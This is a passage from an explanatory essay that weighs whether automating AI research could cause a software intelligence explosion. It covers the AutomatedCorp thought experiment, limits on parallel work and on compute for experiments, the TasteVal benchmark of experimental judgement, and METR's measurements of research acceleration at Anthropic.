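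Waiting for experiments still reduces the benefit of faster researchers. If waiting takes up 10% of a project's time, researchers who think 50 times as fast finish the project only 8.5 times as fast.

### Three imaginary companies

Nobody has measured λ for an AI company with hundreds of thousands of researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland try to work around this by comparing three hypothetical companies that use the same total computing power.

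| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | all world-class |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total use of chips | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

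NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent a single calendar year in which its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Its chip count looks small only because the same chip-years are spread over 50 years of thinking. The comparison also excludes any benefit from very long training runs, since in reality AutomatedCorp could not train a model for five years.

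The argument then runs as follows:

1. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and none of its best people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire progress in a tenth of its year or less, which is about five weeks.
2. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's time and 50 times its staff. After the penalties of 0.7 and 0.3, the two differences in staff are worth about the same.
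3. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should therefore speed up progress about as much as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp does, or at least roughly tenfold. Their best guess is a factor of 20.

The multiplier covers algorithmic progress (better software and training methods) but not gains from additional chips. Before adjusting for quality, AutomatedCorp has about 160 times NormalCorp's labour (50 × 3.2), so a multiplier of 10 to 20 already implies that most of the extra labour is lost. If waiting were the only cause of the loss, a multiplier of 10 would mean that NormalCorp spends about 9% of its research time waiting, and a multiplier of 20 about 4%.

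The starting guess about SlowCorp is an intuition, so the comparison can't establish the multiplier. But anyone who thinks that slower staff would cripple a company and that much faster staff would barely help it has to explain why human researchers happen to be just fast enough that more speed stops mattering.

### Why the two jumps might differ

Greenblatt and Lifland consider two such explanations themselves. First, people need time to get started, so a year of work may achieve more than 50 times what a week does, which would exaggerate SlowCorp's handicap. They suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. Second, a company may depend on a few outstanding people, and losing them could hurt SlowCorp more than making everyone outstanding helps AutomatedCorp.

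A more serious possibility is that companies have already balanced their spending on staff and chips. They would then be like a farmer with the right amount of water for a field, who would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI companies are in this position. The computing power behind AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, which suggests that research can progress with very different mixtures of labour and chips. Companies also can't hire people who think 50 times as fast at any salary, so they have never been able to buy the right amount of speed.

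Their last argument concerns aliens who have as many chips as humans but think 50 times more slowly, and whose best researchers are only as good as the human median. These aliens could write the same essay, and the jump to an automated company would look to them much like the jump from SlowCorp to NormalCorp looks to a human reader. If the aliens would be wrong to dismiss the benefits of automation, humans need specific evidence about the limits of research before dismissing those benefits themselves.

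One critic of the essay questioned whether SlowCorp is a fair starting point. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and NormalCorp has 2,500, and researchers developed today's methods for a ratio closer to NormalCorp's. A company that landed in SlowCorp's position overnight would struggle. A company that had always had few and slow researchers would have automated more of its experiments and learned to finish large training runs in a day, so it would fall behind by less, though the critic could not guess by how much. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore SlowCorp's difficulty in spreading training runs over so many chips, but that is only part of the problem. The aliens would also have had time to adapt. If an adapted SlowCorp were only five times slower than NormalCorp, the comparison would support a multiplier of about five.

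Another critic thought a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that a multiplier of 10 was more likely than 20. Greenblatt replied that even with λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is worth about a fivefold increase in speed, and that AutomatedCorp's workers also think 50 times as fast. This answers the worry about duplication well, because most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. That reliance on speed also makes the multiplier depend heavily on how much of the research has to wait for experiments.

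A critic objected to the comparison with 2012 on that point, arguing that research may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that the number of such experiments has not grown because the largest runs have grown along with the supply of chips. Greenblatt answered that a developer could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. The critic doubted that experiments on models as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could have led to today's reasoning models, since such small models may be too weak to show whether a method works.

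The two sides disagree partly about how discoveries depend on one another. Extra researchers help little if most discoveries depend on a long chain of earlier ones, but they help more if many routes lead to the same goal, because they can get around a slow step by trying another route. Neither side had data on which description fits AI research better.

### A ceiling on useful effort

In the standard equation, enough researchers can achieve any pace of progress, despite the penalty for working in parallel. At λ = 0.3, a tenfold increase in pace takes about 2,200 times as many researchers. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* lists several widely used analyses of AI and growth that rely on this type of model, so an error in how it treats parallel work would affect much of the literature.

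Trammell argues that it is an error. However many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell therefore adds another input to the model, called parallelization technology, which is whatever allows researchers to divide work, carry it out at the same time and recombine the results:

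**useful effort = the smaller of research inputs and the amount that parallelization technology can absorb**

An accurate simulator of the factory would raise this limit, because engineers could test many changes at once without stopping the production line. Software that coordinates teams of agents raises the limit for AI research.

Trammell sees at least two reasons why there is a ceiling on the speed of AI research. The first is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. The second is that researchers have to coordinate, which involves making plans that don't overlap, learning from each other's results and choosing among promising directions. AI copies are easier to coordinate than people, so Trammell expects automation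 to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. After that, the ceiling would again rise only as fast as researchers improve the technology.

What happens after that depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling never matters and the standard model holds.
2. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without end, but more slowly than the standard model predicts.
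3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

Past growth can't show which case applies. Trammell thinks the shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, so the ceiling has had little effect on the data. Still, if the quality of AI software has grown more slowly than the effort behind it, research on fixed resources will not explode in Trammell's model either. If it has grown faster, it remains unclear whether research will explode until someone estimates how quickly the ceiling can rise.

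Trammell's proposed experiment, in which larger and larger groups of agents work for the same fixed period, could provide such an estimate. A suitable problem is training NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible, which programmers already compete to do. Researchers would look for the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, then measure how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The tests of 100-agent teams by Wang and colleagues come close to finding that size, but they don't measure the effect of better tools, which is what separates the three cases.

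Trammell's underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests a second approach that needs no new agents. Researchers could study past improvements to NanoGPT and check whether each one works without the others. People could have discovered independent improvements at the same time, but improvements that help only in combination with earlier ones probably had to come in sequence. METR (2026) estimated the returns to human effort on the same problem and found that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in labour. That estimate lets us compare agents' progress with humans', but it doesn't show how many people could have worked on an improvement at once.

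### When a research multiplier feeds on itself

AutomatedCorp has a fixed number of researchers. A real company that automates its research would use the resulting improvements to run more or better copies on the same chips, and these would produce further improvements. In the simplest version of the model, AI does all the research and effort E grows in proportion to software quality A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, so everything depends on the ratio:

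**r = λ ÷ β**

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* states that progress accelerates if and only if r is greater than 1. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, so progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

Chan and colleagues work through an example using average values from three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. In it, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After roughly nine doublings and a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

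A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means extra researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, which is the opposite of the penalty that Greenblatt and Lifland assume and of what most tests of agent teams have found. If λ were 0.7 and β were also halved, r would stay the same, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the previous one, and the tenfold pace would arrive after about 32 months instead of 17. Progress accelerates when r > 1, and how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. The example also leaves out the jump in labour when automation first succeeds, which is the subject of the AutomatedCorp comparison.

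The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that r exceeds 1. The central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of them the 90% interval includes values below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the period behind the estimates, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. But most estimates omit improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including these would raise the estimates of r.

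### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

Using the ratio r means treating all researchers as interchangeable units of labour, so that enough mediocre ones could always replace an outstanding one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI considers this implausible and replaces the single condition with two.

The first concerns efficiency, the amount of research that copies produce per chip on tasks they can already do. Efficiency has to rise faster than ideas become harder to find. If it doesn't, automating more tasks only spreads the same AI workforce over more work.

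The second concerns capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, because the tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest. At the paper's baseline values, halving the share of human-only tasks increases the maximum research output from unlimited AI labour about sixfold. The human-only share must keep shrinking fast enough, but it need not reach zero.

To check the first condition, Tadepalli compares two growth rates. The efficiency of AI on fixed tasks has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading developers about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of cumulative research has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, a return of 1.07. The loop keeps going if the return is above 1, meaning that efficiency more than doubles.

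For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete. This maximum length has been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's tasks, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that remains for humans. After removing the part of the trend that comes from additional computing power, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45.

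Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs, both conditions hold 49% of the time. Only the capability condition holds in another 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result. An intelligence explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

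The number of copies can be the bottleneck even for a developer that can already run millions, because the loop can keep accelerating progress only if that number keeps multiplying on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli's model also leaves out computing power for experiments and any ceiling of the kind Trammell describes, so meeting both conditions might not be enough.

Other channels could strengthen the loop. *TasteVal* discusses an economic estimate of how much more research AI does with each point gained on ECI, an index of general capability. The gain would have to exceed 0.154 per point, or roughly 15%, for the loop to sustain itself, and recent productivity figures imply about 0.09. That estimate covers only the work done by each unit of inference. *TasteVal* measures whether better models also choose better experiments, which would yield more progress from the same computing power for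 experiments. When its measurements replace the previous assumptions in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the share of simulations in which better judgement alone makes progress accelerate without end rises from 51% to 88%. The paper describes such results as naive extrapolations.

Feedback can also come from outside AI software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include technological links between fields of research and the extra money that a growing economy can spend on it. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, a point at which the model's output becomes infinite. These feedback loops make an explosion possible even when returns in software alone would be too weak to produce one, but it takes time to build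 laboratories and chip factories with the extra money.

### Faster machines and shorter generations

Computer scientists had proposed earlier models based on speed. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the research behind Moore's law. Each time they double the speed of computers, they also double their own speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed in the model becomes infinite.

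Hans Moravec later showed that the speed need not double every time. It is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first, so that the tenth is 100 times as fast and the twentieth 400 times. If the first generation lasts two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit and the model never reaches infinity.

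Ord argues that recent economic models overlook what he calls the generation time, which is the time for one trip round the loop. Developers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help to build its successor, but those models assume that each improvement feeds into the next immediately. If a generation always takes a year, only five generations fit into five years, and capability stays finite however much each one improves on the last. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

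More copies of a model can make each new generation a bigger improvement. Faster copies can do this too, and can also bring the next generation sooner, but they shorten only their own part of the development loop. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of that time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient methods shorten training, but it is unclear how much time either can save.

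Suppose no generation in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months. The researchers would be 16 times as fast as at the start after 45 months, just as in the original version. Their speed would then double every three months. At the four-year mark, when the original model reaches infinite speed, they would be 32 times as fast as at the start, and a year later 512 times as fast. The minimum prevents the singularity, but speed still grows 16-fold each year.

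Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each generation must take. Some improvement loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software tools around itself, but they improve a small part of the system and their gains probably run out soon. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology can take decades. Ord therefore sketches a sequence in which progress accelerates while AI shortens the generations, settles into fast exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and levels off as the remaining improvements run out.

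A few months of acceleration would not show how far this process will go. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the pattern would suggest a singularity under a standard economic model, but it would also fit growth that speeds up forever without reaching one. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

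## Why computing power for experiments may hold research back

AI researchers test a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the result. They can use theory to choose what to try, but it rarely predicts the outcome well enough to replace the trial. An automated AI developer therefore needs the same chips both to run the copies that do the research and to run their experiments.

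### Chips for researchers and chips for experiments

So far, experiments have used far more of the chips than running AI models as researchers has. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs only about 10%. The share used to run AI researchers is growing quickly from a very low base. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start of that period.

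Some of the waiting would remain even if chips were plentiful. During training, the chips process a batch of text, update the model's weights, and start the next batch with the new weights. Each update depends on the one before it, so a million idle AI copies can't make the run finish sooner. A run of 500,000 updates at ten seconds each takes about 58 days. More chips can shorten each update by sharing the batch, until exchanging results adds more time than the shared arithmetic saves.

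A developer can also shorten a run by making it smaller. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of a two-month run and a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. The developer could use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable. Each generation would then improve less than if the developer had used the whole gain to make the model more capable.

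### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy would have that person's abilities but think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times the labour. In the scenario, computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate, and the company gets extra chips to run the copies. The scenario is favourable because a real company would have to buy those chips or take them from experiments.

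The researchers estimated the speed-up for a project of their own and for AI progress as a whole. They also estimated how much particular improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Own project | AI progress overall | No bugs in experiments | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5–3× | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× |
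| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | less than for bugs | more than for bugs |
| 3 | 8–11×, possibly much more | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | 2–5× | very large |
| 5 | no estimate | 3–10× | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× |

Forethought summarises the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times the current pace. Even a 20-fold speed-up is small compared with a 900-fold increase in labour. Most of the researchers said the main reason for the gap was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra labour would not speed up research enormously.

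They disagreed most about how much more the copies could learn from each experiment. One thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that the copies might pick more of those. Another said many people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can get at it. They expected larger gains for small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the effort, than for large ones, which researchers usually test at a smaller scale first.

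They also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress to happen ten times as fast, but ten years of progress only about three times as fast. Researcher 5 expected three years of progress to happen three times as fast, and ten years of progress five to ten times as fast. One interviewee thought returns would diminish once the copies had made the improvements that need no extra computing power. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, within three to ten years, and thought the copies would make it much sooner.

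Interviews with five people from the interviewers' professional networks can't settle the question. But although Forethought considers these five most representative of researchers who expect fast progress, even they expected most of the extra labour to go to waste.

### How easily labour can replace experiments

Economists describe this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. Let K be the computing power for experiments, L the research labour and γ the weight on computing power. The usual production function is:

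**research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))**

This replaces the count of researchers in the growth model, and λ then determines how much faster progress becomes. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power puts a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers there are. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling but gives diminishing returns to labour.

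Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1. Computing power for experiments stays fixed while labour rises to 900:

- With σ = 0.5, effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/900) = 2.0.
- With σ = 2, effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × √900)² = 15.5² = 240.

The same increase in labour doubles research effort in one case and multiplies it by 240 in the other.

| σ | Effort with 900 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
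|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | about 30 |
| 1 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 240 | no ceiling |

If we ignore duplicated work and keep the equal weights, the interviewees' range of 2 to 20 corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93. If duplicated work explains part of the loss, σ is higher, because labour and experiments are then easier to substitute for each other than the speed-ups suggest.

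The result also depends on the weights given to labour and computing power. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that computing power takes 59% to 75% of research spending at leading developers, with two thirds as their central value. Giving computing power a weight of two thirds lowers the ceiling for σ = 0.5 from 2 to 1.5. With σ = 1, 900 times the labour then yields about 10 times the effort instead of 30.

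The formula also shows how a developer should divide its chips. Suppose the weights are equal again, and the developer's research chips could supply 900 times the current labour if they only ran copies. With σ = 0.5, the copies should get only 3% of the chips, which raises research effort to 1.9 times the starting level. Giving them half would cancel the gain, because 450 times the labour would have only half as many experiments to work with. With σ = 1, the copies should get half the chips, and effort rises 15-fold. With σ = 2, they should get 99.9%, for a 225-fold rise. A developer that misjudges σ could therefore waste most of its chips.

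### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If it can easily replace labour, the companies should have used much more of it per employee as its price fell. When the price of computing power relative to wages falls to a tenth, a company with σ = 0.5 uses 3.2 times as much per employee, while one with σ = 2 uses 100 times as much.

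The first version of their model counts raw computing power and gives σ = 2.58. With equal weights, 900 times the labour would then increase research effort about 300-fold.

The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Training runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them. This version gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour without extra experiments adds nothing to research output.

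The choice between the two versions depends on whether research needs experiments near the size of the latest models, which the data can't show. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effects they wanted to compare. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

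The OpenAI figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs, which is 27 times the ratio from the other source. The two sources probably define research and training differently. A constant error would not affect the estimates of σ, but the size of the gap shows that outsiders know little about the main input.

The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below 1 and so implies a ceiling, which the original did not.

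Whether software progress can keep accelerating on its own depends on σ. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r, the return to research effort, is above 1. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, a two-thirds weight on computing power divides r by three. The central estimates of r for three fields of AI research then fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for acceleration. Forethought's report is more optimistic because it adds gains from new capabilities and from improvements made after initial training. Its guess is that r is between 1 and 4 now and would be between 0.5 and 2 with a fixed stock of chips.

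Ho and Whitfill think we would learn more from experiments than from further analysis of the existing data. A developer could assign computing budgets to researchers at random and compare how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI researchers to make this cheaper. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

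### Ways to learn more from the same chips

Researchers might ease the computing bottleneck by running smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, as Forethought's report points out. If experiments that small were always informative enough, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. But this would be a one-off gain, and researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones to prevent the bottleneck from returning.

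Some methods don't carry over between small and large models. One of the Forethought interviewees suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not improve GPT-2 although it works well on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in training efficiency might come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, methods for initial training have improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for frontier models.

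Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula, in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

**capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T**

If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more chips. A less pessimistic explanation for the pattern is that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for other methods and find them.

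Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that near-frontier experiments can't be essential to algorithmic progress. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can run fewer such experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against the version of the model with σ close to zero. It is weaker against the idea that researchers need growing computing power, because training runs grew throughout those ten years and their larger scale may have made new methods useful.

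More efficient software also lets researchers run more experiments. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that quality. One interviewee expected a twofold speed-up from each of four sources: lower-precision arithmetic, model architecture, data selection, and the algorithms that adjust the weights. If these gains multiplied fully, experiments would run 16 times as fast. But the interviewee said researchers would still need computing power to test these improvements. And if the developer uses the gains to train larger models, experiments at the frontier have to grow too, so researchers can't run more of them.

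Finally, researchers could rely more on reasoning and less on experiments. Forethought's report suggests that they might find mistakes before an experiment starts, analyse every result in more depth and stop a run as soon as it has answered the question. They could also concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as prompts, fine-tuning and the software around a model. Forethought argues that a shortage of computing power would hold research back only if all these ways around it failed.

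That note also questions applying economists' estimates of σ from other industries, which run from about 0.45 to 0.87, to AI research. Those studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, a very small range from which to predict the effect of 900 times the labour. They also don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. And companies substitute between labour and capital more easily once they have time to reorganise, which fast AI researchers might do in days. The note's best guess for AI research is a σ between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software progress alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. This judgement is uncertain because it concerns a ceiling nobody has observed and is based partly on conversations with researchers.

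### Measuring better experimental judgement

*TasteVal*, published in October 2026, directly tests whether AI researchers can learn more from the same chips. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code, which separates judgement from programming skill. The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100.

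Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline. If the baseline expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. In the production function, better judgement has the same effect as more computing power for experiments. With σ = 0.5 and 900 times the labour, a multiplier of 2.3 raises research effort from 2.0 to 4.6. Better judgement therefore raises the maximum research effort, which adding copies with the same judgement could not do.

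The result also fits the optimists among the interviewees better than the sceptics. Two interviewees expected better design to make experiments at least twice as fast, and two expected gains of 10% to 15%. Opus 5.5 beat the sceptics' figure even against the best experts on each task, but the bottom of the interval was only just above that figure.

Progress looks slower when measured by the quality of a model's final result compared with the expert's, which has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up. So models are quickly getting better at reaching a good result with little computing power, but the best result they can reach in 40 hours is improving much more slowly.

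The tasks are also easier to learn from than much real research, because they return a clean score within minutes. When *TasteVal* hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models also interpreted noisy results less carefully than the best humans. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

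None of the 540 submissions that *TasteVal* classified contained a component missing from the existing literature. The human experts invented nothing either, so this result may reflect the tasks as much as the models. More important for the bottleneck argument, every experiment ran on one chip. The multiplier therefore supports the reply that AI can choose experiments better, but it is not evidence on whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones.

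*TasteVal* also tested how far reasoning can replace trials. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. They have closed half the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030. For now, these predictions can help a researcher skip some unpromising experiments, but most experiments still have to be run.

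Better judgement may not be enough to sustain a feedback loop while people still do part of the work. *TasteVal* puts its results into Cunningham and colleagues' economic model and finds that progress sustains itself under most of their assumptions if AI directs all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop fails once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Experiments very likely take more than that today, given Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computing power as a whole.

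### Laboratories, clinical trials and mathematics

In many sciences, the slow step happens outside a computer. More chips can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those years go to trials in people, even infinitely fast researchers would finish only 1.7 times as fast.

For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to speed up drug development and high-energy physics less than computer science or computational biology. It calculates how much more thinking it would take to make technology advance ten times as fast, assuming σ = 1 and λ = 0.75. If thinking were the only input, it would take about 22 times as much. If thinking has a weight of 70% and laboratories and physical work stay fixed, it would take 80 times as much. With a weight of only a third, roughly labour's share of spending in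 AI research, the same formula gives 10,000 times as much. If σ were 0.7, no amount of thinking would be enough at either weight.

AI could still help such fields by designing more informative experiments, reusing old data and replacing some physical tests with simulations. A well-funded developer could also run more trials in parallel. One Forethought interviewee thought the best use of abundant AI reasoning might be to build laboratories that produce results faster, since fields such as robotics depend on data from the physical world.

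Mathematics has almost none of these constraints. A proof needs no laboratory or training run, and a computer can check it once it is written in a formal language. A developer can give nearly all its chips to copies that search for proofs. The copies' progress is then limited mainly by their ability, duplicated work and steps that must wait for earlier ones. If experiments are the main bottleneck in AI research, copies should speed it up much less than they speed up mathematics.

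## What speed and parallel running have done for research so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research. Over the period measured, their models improved and their researchers ran many more copies of them, so most of the gains have at least two possible causes.

### Trials, surveys and counts of code

The most reliable way to measure a productivity gain from AI is to randomly assign when people may use it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

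Most participants in the first trial used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than later models. A follow-up (METR, 2026) found that newer models probably speed developers up, but that selection effects had made the study design unreliable. The first trial still shows that surveys can mislead, because its participants were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

Surveys report much larger gains. METR cites a gain of about 4 times from the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview (the document on abilities and risks that comes with a new model) and one of about 2 times from its own survey. Both sources urge a great deal of caution. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a fourfold gain, taken literally, very unlikely. It would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off giving up AI if every technical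 employee could instead work four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before. The company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Thomas Kwa argues in a note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than double an individual researcher's productivity. Neither figure measures the effect on the company's overall pace, since researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for them to finish.

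### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from August to October 2026, including scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, spending on agents and about 15 interviews with staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of ECI, the index of general capability. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates overall that the pace on well-specified tasks has doubled, though its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

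METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't account for how long it has lasted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that split, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI would add the other 0.8. The 80% covers all use of AI in research, so it combines the effects of better models, more agents and faster agents. Staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, and less from agents working on their own.

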